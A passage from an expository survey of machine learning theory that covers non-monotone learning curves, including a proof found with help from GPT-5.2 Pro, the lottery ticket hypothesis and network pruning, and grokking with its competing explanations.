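The damage from a rare point shrinks as n grows, because the common points gradually outweigh it. But the chance that the training set contains a rare point grows in proportion to n, and at first it grows faster than the damage shrinks. The expected error is the product of this chance and the damage, plus the error on the rare point itself. It rises by about 24 per cent between one example and a hundred, and only then starts to fall.

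Loog and colleagues proved that, with suitably chosen data, adding more data can increase the error at any sample size. Their proof covers linear models trained with squared, absolute or hinge loss, and estimating the variance of a normal distribution. Adding a penalty does not reliably prevent this, and in one of their examples it made a monotone learning curve non-monotone. These results are consistent with the classical bounds, which tighten as n grows, because the actual error can rise and fall while staying below them.

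### What has been settled since 2019

Standard learning methods do not always improve with more data. Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Open Problem*, asked theorists to find out when adding one example improves expected performance. Part of this question goes back to a 1996 textbook, in which Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi conjectured that no classification method can both approach the lowest possible error for every source of data and have a learning curve that never rises. Vladimir Pestov refuted this conjecture for problems with two classes by constructing such a method. In 2022 *Monotone Learning* showed how to turn any classification algorithm into a monotone one with similar performance. The conversion is efficient and treats the original algorithm as a black box.

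In the counterexample with the line, the model is wrong because no slope fits both points. That left open whether standard methods are monotone when their assumptions are true. Viering and colleagues asked this about a simple case, in which the model correctly assumes that the data come from a normal distribution with a known mean, and the task is to estimate the variance. The standard method is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the variance that makes the observed data most probable. Here that variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

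Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, proved that the learning curve for this problem always falls. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra loss from predicting new data with the estimated distribution instead of the true one. For n examples it is

½[ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2) + n/(n − 2) − 1],

where ψ, the digamma function, is the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function. The error is infinite for one or two examples, 0.816 for three, 0.365 for four, 0.227 for five and 0.073 for ten.

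To see that it always falls, write t for n/2. The slope of the error then has the same sign as

ψ′(t) − 1/t − 1/(t − 1)².

The function ψ′(t) is the infinite sum 1/t² + 1/(t + 1)² + 1/(t + 2)² and so on. Each term after the first is less than a difference of two fractions. For example, 1/(t + 1)² is less than 1/t − 1/(t + 1). When we add these differences, everything cancels except 1/t, so ψ′(t) is less than 1/t² + 1/t. Since 1/t² is less than 1/(t − 1)², the slope is negative.

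An unreleased version of OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro found the original proof, for normal distributions in any number of dimensions. The public version then proved the result on its first attempt. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced the work on 11 December 2025. Sellke and Yin gave the model no proof strategy. They asked simple follow-up questions, checked the proofs and edited the text. They found one mathematical mistake, which did not affect the results. The model extended the theorem to normal distributions with an unknown mean and to the scale of gamma distributions. It also proved that each additional example helps less than the one before.

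The general question about maximum likelihood remains open. For a broad family of distributions, Sellke and Yin proved that the curve never rises if the true and estimated distributions swap roles in the divergence, a result close to known facts. They also recall a guarantee for Bayesian methods, which average over all possible truths according to a prior. If the prior is correct, the expected loss of the best Bayesian prediction never rises with more data. This explains the steady improvement in the last row of the table above, because the best penalty there gives the same answer as a Bayesian method with the correct prior. *Sub-Gaussian Concentration and Entropic Normality of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (2026) poses a related problem. As the sample grows, the distribution of a suitably scaled sample mean never moves further from a normal distribution. Some estimators based on the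 order of the data, such as the median, lack this property, and it is not known when maximum likelihood estimators have it.

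## 2018 to 2026: Small networks hidden inside large ones

Networks with more weights than examples can predict well, but most of their weights are unnecessary after training. *Pruning* means deleting these weights. Engineers found that pruning often didn't reduce accuracy, but they believed that the remaining small network could not have learned the task as well by itself. An experiment published in 2018 contradicted this belief, and later work corrected both the original belief and the conclusion drawn from the experiment.

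### Easy to prune, hard to train

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained image classifiers, deleted all weights below a threshold and trained the remaining ones further, sometimes repeating the last two steps. AlexNet went from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no rise in error on ImageNet. Han and colleagues advised starting the further training from the surviving weights' trained values. They argued that such networks contain "fragile co-adapted features", which gradient descent finds when it trains the full network but not when it retrains some layers from new random values.

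Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, removed whole filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. On CIFAR-10, a pruned 56-layer network had a test error of 6.94 per cent if it kept its trained weights and 8.69 per cent if it was trained from scratch. The researchers suggested that networks with a small capacity may be difficult to train. *Building Efficient ConvNets using Redundant Feature Pruning* (2018) repeated the comparison with another pruning rule and got 6.88 and 7.66 per cent.

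Starting from scratch meant drawing new random weights. The results therefore showed that a typical random start did worse than the trained weights, but not that every start would. The experiments left out an obvious candidate, the large network's own initial random weights.

### Resetting the survivors

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried exactly those weights. Their procedure has five steps:

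1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, often 20 per cent, choosing those closest to zero. The list of deleted and surviving positions is the *mask*.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its value in the saved copy.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough.

Deleting 20 per cent of the remaining weights each time leaves 51 per cent after three rounds and 3.5 per cent after fifteen. Frankle and Carbin called a small network a *winning ticket* if, trained alone from its saved weights, it reaches its own lowest loss on held-out data in no more steps than the full network takes to reach its lowest, with test accuracy at least as high at that point. The *lottery ticket hypothesis* is that every dense network with random initial weights contains such a ticket with far fewer weights.

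On MNIST, they used a network with 266,000 weights. With 21 per cent of them left, it reached its lowest held-out loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network. With 13.5 per cent left, its test error was more than 0.3 percentage points lower. Only at 3.6 per cent, or fewer than 10,000 weights, did it fall back to the full network's performance. The gains were larger for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10:

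| Network | Fastest learning, compared with the full network | Largest drop in test error |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 3.5 times as fast, with 8.8% of weights kept | 3.4 points, with 4.6% kept |
| Four | 3.5 times as fast, with 9.2% kept | 3.5 points, with 11.1% kept |
| Six | 2.5 times as fast, with 15.1% kept | 3.3 points, with 26.4% kept |

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random weights. On MNIST, with 21 per cent of the weights left, the winning ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as this control, and its error was half a percentage point lower. The control began to do worse than the full network at that size, but the ticket did not until only 2.9 per cent of the weights remained. The mask alone therefore cannot explain the ticket's success, although it did help two of the convolutional networks at moderate levels of pruning.

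The mask came from a training run that began with the original weights, so the control does not show that those weights were good in isolation. Frankle and Carbin also found that the weights it kept moved further during training than the others, so they had not started close to their trained values. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In the artificial problem it studies, winning tickets began near the final solution when distance was measured between the features that the network computes. It is unknown whether this holds for ordinary networks.

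Small networks could therefore learn from the start, contrary to what experts had believed, but the only known way to find them was to train the large network first. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that large networks train easily because they contain more small networks that might learn well.

### A fairer test of random restarts

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) also challenged the old belief. They examined six methods that remove whole filters or larger parts, and trained each pruned network from new random weights. They trained one version for as many passes through the data as the large network, and another with roughly as much computation, which allowed more passes because each pass takes less computation in a small network.

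The 56-layer network that Li and colleagues had pruned now had an error of 7.33 per cent when it kept its trained weights. From a random start, the error was 7.46 per cent with equal passes and 6.95 per cent with equal computation, so the old gap had disappeared. Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier researchers might have chosen the settings for their random restarts less carefully and given them too little computation. For this kind of pruning, the belief probably came from a weak baseline.

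The belief held up better when they deleted individual weights. They removed 60 per cent of the convolutional weights from ResNet-50, a standard image network. Its ImageNet error was then 23.9 per cent when it started from the trained weights, and 25.1 per cent when it started from random weights with the larger training budget.

Liu and colleagues also compared winning tickets with fresh random weights, and found that the result depended on the step size. These are the errors on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-50 that had lost 80 per cent of its weights in a single round:

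| Initial step size | Original random weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.08% | 10.29% |
| 0.1 | 8.17% | 8.31% |

The original weights clearly beat random ones only at the smaller step size, which gave worse results for both. Frankle and Carbin had also found that step size mattered. On their deeper networks, the procedure failed at the usual step size of 0.1, and worked only if they lowered it or raised it gradually from zero at the start of training. They agreed that new random weights work for VGG-19 with up to 80 per cent of its weights removed. But when they raised the step size gradually, they found winning tickets with as little as 1.5 per cent of the weights, and at that size new random weights did much worse. The two groups' results differed partly because they had tested different degrees of pruning.

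### Resetting to a point early in training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) explained much of the disagreement. They first confirmed that the original procedure fails for larger networks under standard settings. The table gives test errors in per cent, and "small step" means a tenth of the standard step size.

| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Mask with original weights | Mask with new weights |
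|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 3.5% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-20, small step (CIFAR-10) | 8.6% | 11.2 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
| VGG-16, small step (CIFAR-10) | 5.5% | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-20, standard (CIFAR-10) | 16.8% | 8.3 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| VGG-16, standard (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% | 6.3 | 9.1 | 9.0 |

To find out what distinguished the networks in the first three rows from those in the last two, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of each network on the same data in different random orders. They then mixed the weights of the two trained copies in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between them, and measured the error along that line. If the error stays flat, the two solutions have *linear mode connectivity*, meaning that they lie in one connected region of low loss. Frankle and colleagues called a network *stable* if the error rose by less than two percentage points.

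The smallest linear network, with weights a and b and loss ½(ab − 1)², can illustrate this. The settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 both have zero loss, but halfway between them both weights are zero and the loss is ½. On the straight line between (1, 1) and (2, ½), the loss never rises above about 0.008. If training starts very close to the saddle at zero, a little randomness can determine whether the weights end up both positive or both negative, but once both are clearly positive, the outcome is fixed.

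Full-sized networks behaved similarly. From a random start, all except LeNet were unstable, and halfway along the line their error rose to the level of guessing. Each became stable after some training, ResNet-20 after 3 per cent of it and ResNet-50 after 20 per cent.

The pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable. This suggested a remedy called *rewinding*, which resets the surviving weights to their values from early in training instead of from step zero. The pruned ResNet-20 became stable when Frankle and colleagues rewound it to step 500 out of 63,000, and the pruned ResNet-50 when they rewound it to 5.5 per cent of the way through training. At about the same points, the pruned networks began to match the accuracy of the full ones. Networks with random masks or new random weights stayed unstable and less accurate at every rewinding point, except LeNet,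 which was nearly stable.

Stability and accuracy occur together at many levels of pruning but not all, and the experiments do not prove that one causes the other. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) cites a related finding that winning tickets train into the same region as the pruned version of the trained network. Together, these results suggest that a ticket succeeds by returning to a solution the large network has already found, which requires a starting point from which training reliably reaches it.

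Rewinding also changes the claim, because the small network no longer starts from random weights. By step 500, ResNet-20 has processed 64,000 images, more than one pass through CIFAR-10. Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped calling these networks winning tickets. They had shown that larger networks contain a good small network early in training, but had not shown that they contain one before training. The original hypothesis could still be true for larger networks, because the procedure is only one way to search for winning tickets.

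### Masks chosen before training

If a good mask exists at or near the start of training, finding it without training the large network would save a lot of computation. Several groups proposed rules for doing this. SNIP keeps the weights whose removal would change the loss most, GraSP is designed to preserve the flow of gradients, and SynFlow scores the paths through the network without using any data.

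*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared these three rules with simply keeping the largest initial weights. On VGG-16, the best rules could remove 59 per cent of the weights without losing accuracy. Random deletion could remove 20 per cent, and pruning after training could remove 93 per cent.

They then shuffled each mask at random within every layer, and none of the four methods lost accuracy. Drawing new initial weights did no harm either. GraSP did equally well when they inverted it to keep the weights it rated worst. The only useful information in these masks was therefore how many weights to keep in each layer, and their inventors' reasons for choosing particular weights explained little. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that reinitializing and shuffling barely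 affected the distribution of the surviving weights' values.

The same treatments do reduce accuracy when pruning follows training. Frankle and colleagues found that all the pruning rules except GraSP performed better, and became more sensitive to shuffling, when applied later in training. The problem therefore seems to lie in pruning at the very start, though they could not identify the cause.

### Good subnetworks with untrained weights

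The *strong* lottery ticket hypothesis is instead that a large random network already contains a subnetwork that performs well without any training of its weights. It grew out of *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019), which investigated what features of the original weights a ticket needs.

In the small networks that Frankle and Carbin had used, new random initial weights trained about as well as the original ones if each weight kept its original sign. This worked even when all the surviving weights in a layer were set to the same magnitude. Completely new weights get about half the signs wrong, and Zhou and colleagues suggested that training has difficulty moving weights across zero. They also observed that pruning tends to delete weights that were already moving towards zero during training, so applying a mask makes some of the same changes that training would.

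This led them to apply masks to untrained networks. In one version, a simple rule kept the weights that had become large in an earlier training run without changing sign. In another, gradient descent adjusted the probability of keeping each weight while the weights stayed fixed. Guessing would give an error of 90 per cent on both datasets.

| Weights and mask | Test error, MNIST | Test error, CIFAR-10 (six convolutional layers) |
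|---|---|---|
| Random weights, mask from the simple rule | 20.7% | 76.0% |
| Random weights, learned mask | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| The same, with weights rescaled to make up for deleted ones | 2.2% | 23.7% |
| Trained weights, no mask | 2.3% | 21.7% |

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and Kembhavi, 2019) extended this to ImageNet. A wide version of ResNet-50 with random weights contained a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its performance. These subnetworks are untrained only in the sense that their weights keep their random values. A network with 266,000 weights has 2²⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible subnetworks, and the search for a good one uses labelled examples, just as ordinary training does.

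### Why a little extra width is enough

Eran Malach and others proved the strong lottery ticket hypothesis for fully connected ReLU networks in 2020. According to *LotteryCodec* (2025), they showed that one can approximate any target network by pruning a random network whose size is polynomial in the target's. Later in 2020, Laurent Orseau and others, and separately Ankit Pensia and others, showed that the random network need only be larger than the target by a logarithmic factor.

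The simplest approach is to look for a random weight close to each target weight. If the random weights are evenly spread between −1 and 1, about one in 1,000 lies within 0.001 of a typical target, so we need roughly 1,000 candidates for each target. To get within 0.000001, we need roughly a million.

Pensia and others instead used sums, since a pruned network can keep several parallel connections whose contributions add up. Twenty random numbers have 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million, and the sums of these subsets mostly fall within a range of a few units. Typically, hundreds of them lie within 0.001 of the target. Each further number doubles the number of subsets, so ten more make the achievable error about a thousand times smaller. The number of random numbers needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. The argument is named after the *subset-sum problem*, the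 task of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total.

The construction turns this into a network by replacing each connection of the target with a group of random hidden units. A unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v passes on uv times its input if u and the input are both positive. Keeping the right subset of these units makes the products uv add up to approximately the target weight. A second subset, with negative u, handles negative inputs in the same way. Each layer of the target becomes two random layers. Errors accumulate across connections, so a larger target needs greater precision at each connection, but this too adds only a logarithmic factor to the width.

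The proof assumes that we already know the target's weights, so it gives no method of learning them. It also does not cover training the subnetwork, which was the subject of the original hypothesis.

### A compression theorem for a modified network

*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) addresses training directly. Its theorem uses the fact that swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. In a very wide layer, many units have nearly the same weights, so a few of them can replace the rest.

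Suppose three units each have a single weight, with values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. We can drop the middle one and count each of the others 1.5 times. The total count and the sum of the weights are both still 3. If each unit contributes eʷ to the output, where w is its weight, the total changes only from 8.182 to 8.196. Also matching the sums of the squares, cubes and higher powers of the weights reduces the error further, but requires keeping more units.

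Wang and colleagues prove that a layer of d units with m weights each can shrink in this way to a number of units proportional to

(log(d/ε))ᵐ,

where ε is the permitted difference between the two networks' predictions after training. The choice of units depends only on the initial weights, so it requires no prior training run. In one experiment, they reduced a layer from 10,000 units to 1,000, and the loss curves of the two networks were almost indistinguishable throughout training.

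Wang and colleagues call this result the *dynamical* lottery ticket hypothesis and describe it as a stronger variant of the original. It is stronger because it requires the small network to follow the same course of training as the large one, but it concerns a different kind of small network. A new multiplier scales the outgoing weights of each surviving unit, and the training rule must divide the unit's gradient by that multiplier. The proof also assumes that the output after training depends smoothly on the initial weights. This excludes ReLU networks, although the experiments used them. It is still unknown how far the layers of a deep network can shrink. Wang and colleagues also write that nobody has proved the original hypothesis.

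The formula also gives little or no reduction for layers of ordinary size. Ignoring constant factors, even with only ten weights per unit, the tenth power of log d is smaller than d only if the layer has more than about 3 × 10¹⁵ units. The reduction from 10,000 units to 1,000 was for a function of two inputs. Wang and colleagues hope that real networks and data have a simpler structure than their number of dimensions suggests, but say that their algorithm is too slow and needs too much memory when units have many weights.

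### What practice has gained

Frankle and Carbin hoped that winning tickets would reduce the computation needed for training. But their procedure for finding a ticket trains a network 15 or more times, and *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) still describes the repeated cycles as computationally intensive. Even after a ticket is found, training it may save little time, because its deleted weights are scattered irregularly and skipping them does little to speed up ordinary hardware.

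Rewinding has been more useful for compressing trained networks. Frankle and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alex Renda and others in which it matched or outperformed the standard method of training the surviving weights further at a small step size. They also cite work by Ari Morcos and others, who reused tickets from one image task on another, so that one search served both tasks. Random networks can be stored compactly, because a mask and the seed of a random number generator are enough to reconstruct all the weights. *LotteryCodec* uses this idea to compress images.

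Engineers who want a network that runs faster on ordinary hardware can often use Liu and colleagues' simpler alternative. If they decide in advance how many filters each layer should have, they can build the smaller network directly and train it sufficiently from random weights.

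## 2021 to 2026: Grokking, or generalisation long after memorisation

A pruned network's success can depend on the first few per cent of training, but practitioners had a working rule that further training is useless or harmful once training error is near zero and test error has stopped improving. In *early stopping*, which applies this rule, the developer regularly measures the error on held-out examples, ends the run when that error stops falling, and keeps the version with the lowest error.

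In 2021, researchers found tasks on which this procedure misses a nearly perfect solution. The network memorises its training examples, does no better than chance on new ones for a very long time, and then learns to get almost all of them right. They named this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

The rule was more a habit than a published prediction, so this reversal is less clear-cut than most. Power, Burda and colleagues wrote in *Grokking* (2022) that practitioners were used to small late gains in accuracy but considered a second fall in test loss unusual. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues wrote in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that grokking challenges the practice of early stopping. Earlier results had hinted at the effect. Boosting kept improving on test data after its training error reached zero, and in 2019 Nakkiran and colleagues saw double descent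 over training time.

### Division modulo 97

Power and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where x/y is the number z for which zy and x leave the same remainder when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 3 comes after 2.

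Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely rose above chance until step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The test loss started to rise at about step 100, so early stopping based on it would have ended the run with 99.99 per cent of the steps left. Most of the team's experiments had a limit of 100,000 steps, and this run would have looked like a failure at that point.

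The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network needed 25 to 30 per cent of the table. In that range, each percentage point of data removed increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, so going from 30 to 25 per cent would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings, but the researchers switched it off for the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin.

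### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using strong weight decay and 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, but generalised only after about 10,000 passes through the data, or *epochs*.

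Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 evenly spaced around a circle. Adding 50 to 100 means turning 50 places onwards from 100, which passes the starting point and ends at 37, the correct remainder. The network stores each number a as the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs using the standard identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

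sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

The last layer gives every possible answer c a score of

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.

This takes only addition and multiplication by fixed weights, because cos wc and sin wc are constants for each c. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

With a single frequency, the correct answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). We calculate that if all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

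Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent. The network therefore depended on this method, and the rest of its output made its predictions slightly worse. Other networks may do the addition differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that networks trained with different settings learn different mechanisms for the same task.

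### What changed while test accuracy stood still

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two *progress measures*. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when those five are removed. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so removing five hardly affects them. If removing the five raises the loss substantially, the network has begun to rely on the general method.

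| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The general method had therefore been growing for about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during that time and steeply afterwards, which suggests that the sudden improvement came when weight decay removed the memorised answers that were still interfering.

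These measures are seriously limited as a warning system because calculating them requires knowing the final network's frequencies. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Other tasks also need different measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the number of dominant frequencies is a good indicator for addition, but the balance between sines and cosines works better for multiplication.

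Simpler continuous quantities can be measured during any training run. Zhao recommends reporting the loss, the margins and the size of the weights alongside accuracy, and using the word "grokking" only for cases with a long delay.

### The cost of memorising

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, so the first explanations focused on the size of the weights. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) plotted training and test loss against weight size. The training loss was L-shaped, staying low once the weights were large enough, while the test loss was U-shaped and low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its examples quickly, but weight decay takes a long time to shrink the weights to the middle range. This account predicts that grokking can be induced on almost any task, and Liu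 and colleagues induced it with images, language and molecules. They also eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

They attributed the dramatic jumps in arithmetic to the learning of structured representations, such as numbers arranged in order. An earlier paper by Ziming Liu and others had shown that, on one addition task, a network generalises perfectly once it has enough examples to determine that structure. This result predicts a threshold in the amount of data.

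*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) derived such a threshold from the size of the weights that memorising requires. As a crude illustration, suppose that memorising adds 1 to the sum of squared weights for every example, while the general method adds 50 however many examples there are. With 30 examples, memorising gives the smaller sum, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. With 500, the general method gives a much smaller sum. Grokking occurs if the network also learns the general method more slowly, because it then memorises first and switches later.

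This led Varma and colleagues to predictions that nobody had tested:

- If a network that has already generalised continues to train on a subset below the threshold, it should go back to memorising and fail on new examples. They called this *ungrokking*.
- The strength of weight decay should not affect the accuracy it ends up with, because it does not change which solution is cheaper.
- Near the threshold, the two solutions might coexist and give middling accuracy, or *semi-grokking*.

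The first two predictions came true, and test accuracy fell sharply from high to almost zero as the subset got smaller. Semi-grokking was possible under the theory but not guaranteed. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended in semi-grokking, one of them with a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Predicting such odd behaviour successfully is strong evidence that the size of the weights a solution needs matters when weight decay is present. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, and speculate that gradient descent has another effect that works in the same direction as weight decay.

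### Features that move late

Kumar and colleagues proposed that grokking occurs when a network moves from *lazy* to *rich* training. In lazy training, the features computed by the hidden units stay almost fixed, and the network behaves like a linear model built on them, as in the proofs for very wide networks. In rich training, the features adapt to the task. In their account, the network first fits its examples with unsuitable features and only later learns better ones.

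In one simple example of grokking, the correct output is ½(β · x)², where β is a hidden direction in the input x. Each hidden unit turns its weighted input h into h + ½εh², with a small ε, so at first the network can produce linear functions much more easily than squares. It fits the training examples partly with a linear function, which makes the test loss rise. Later the hidden weights turn towards β, and the test loss falls. With D inputs, a network with fixed features needs a number of training examples proportional to D², whereas one that learns its features needs roughly D. The delay appears when the number of examples is between those two amounts. The experiment used no weight decay, and the weights grew as the network generalised, so grokking does not require shrinking weights.

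Unlike explanations based on weight size, the theory also predicts that the delay can change while the initial weights stay the same. Multiplying the network's output by a constant α changes how lazy the training is without changing those weights. When Kumar and colleagues reduced α, the delay shrank and then vanished, both on handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. They concluded that large initial weights matter because they are one of several ways to make training lazy. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) accordingly treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point, avoidable with smaller initial weights or larger targets.

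### When rounding stops training

It remained unclear why some networks grok without weight decay while others, usually with less data, stay at chance indefinitely. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced many of these failures to the *softmax*, the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability.

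Once every training answer is right, the network can lower this loss by multiplying all its scores by the same number, which doesn't change any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the gradient pointed largely in this direction. Steps in this direction don't improve generalisation, which explains the delay, and they can eventually stop training altogether. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one's score is 17 higher. Divided by the correct answer's term, the sum in the softmax is 1 + e^(−17), or about 1.00000004, which a computer using the common 32-bit format stores as exactly 1. The calculated loss is then zero, and so is the part of the gradient that would raise the correct answer's score.

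If this *softmax collapse* is the obstacle, avoiding it should allow grokking without weight decay, and several experiments confirmed this:

- With 64-bit numbers, collapse came later and test accuracy rose further. With 16-bit numbers, collapse came earlier.
- On addition modulo 113 with 40 per cent of the pairs, the ordinary softmax left the network at chance. A version that grows linearly instead of exponentially let it generalise, even though its weights grew substantially.
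- When the researchers removed the part of each gradient that merely scales the weights, a transformer learning subtraction reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial phase of memorisation.

This also explains why weight decay works so reliably, because it pulls the weights back along the same direction. Squared error penalises scores that overshoot their targets, so minimising it does not push them up indefinitely. That fits Kumar and colleagues' success with squared error and no weight decay. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in those settings, so rounding cannot be the only obstacle. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes two types of softmax collapse, absorption (as in the example above) and underflow.

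### What the theorems establish

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves the clearest general theorem, for gradient descent with infinitely small steps and very weak weight decay of strength λ. Training first follows the path it would take without weight decay, until it reaches a surface of solutions on which the loss is flat. After a time proportional to 1/λ, it drifts along that surface towards smaller weights.

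The earlier model with two weights and one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and output 5, shows both phases. Suppose the weights start at (4, −2). Gradient descent takes them to (5, 0), which fits the example. Weight decay then gradually removes the part of the starting weights that the example says nothing about, so that at time t they are approximately

(1, 2) + e^(−λt) × (4, −2).

With λ = 0.001, the model fits its training example almost exactly by time 1 but does not reach (1.2, 1.9) until about time 3,000. If the true weights are (1, 2), the correct output for a new input (1, 0) is 1. The model predicts 5 for this input at the start of the drift and 1.2 at time 3,000, while fitting the training example throughout.

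Boursier and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that a network with smaller weights predicts better, because that depends on the data. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks, although Boursier and colleagues saw the same two phases in one. It also assumes that the weights would stay bounded in training without weight decay. This excludes most of the famous examples of grokking, which are classification tasks with the softmax loss. Without weight decay, the weights in those tasks grow without limit once the network fits every label.

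They also write that, as far as they know, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' example, which appears to contradict it, if "fitting" means different things in the two cases. When the squared error is exactly zero, its slope is also zero, so only weight decay can change the weights. Kumar and colleagues' network had fitted its examples imperfectly, so the remaining error could still change its weights.

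Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the whole sequence occurs in linear regression with weight decay, including the final fall in test error. They gave the first rigorous bounds on the length of the delay in terms of the training settings, and showed that suitable settings eliminate it. Grokking therefore needs neither a neural network nor hidden features. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already observed it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Lavie and colleagues add, in a 2026 review, that in several such solvable models one can predict when the jump will occur from the sample size, the regularisation and the geometry of the problem. For neural networks, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still describes the length of the delay as a fundamental unresolved question.

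*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) examined which features appear. Its theorems cover networks with one hidden layer and squared error, and the most precise ones assume that each hidden unit squares its input. At first, the output layer fits the examples using random features, and the hidden units receive mostly noise. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and the small remaining error carries information about the correct labels to the hidden units. In an experiment on addition modulo 71, a network trained on 40 per cent of the pairs grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay.

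Each hidden unit's weights then move towards a peak of a certain function. For addition modulo an odd number M, Tian proved that every peak is a wave of a single frequency, the kind of feature that Nanda and colleagues had found in their transformer. About 2M units are enough to compute every sum, or 224 for M = 113, whereas memorising each pair separately takes M², or 12,769. The peaks remain if the network trains on the order of M log M of the M² pairs, so the share of pairs needed shrinks as M grows. With too little data, the peaks can correspond to memorised examples instead, which would explain ungrokking.

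### Which explanations fit together

Tian's first stage is the lazy phase that Kumar and colleagues described, and the features learned later are more efficient than memorising, as Varma and colleagues had supposed. Tian interprets Prieto and colleagues' modified softmax as a way to slow the initial fit, so that useful gradients reach the hidden units for longer. These accounts therefore mostly describe different parts of one process rather than competing.

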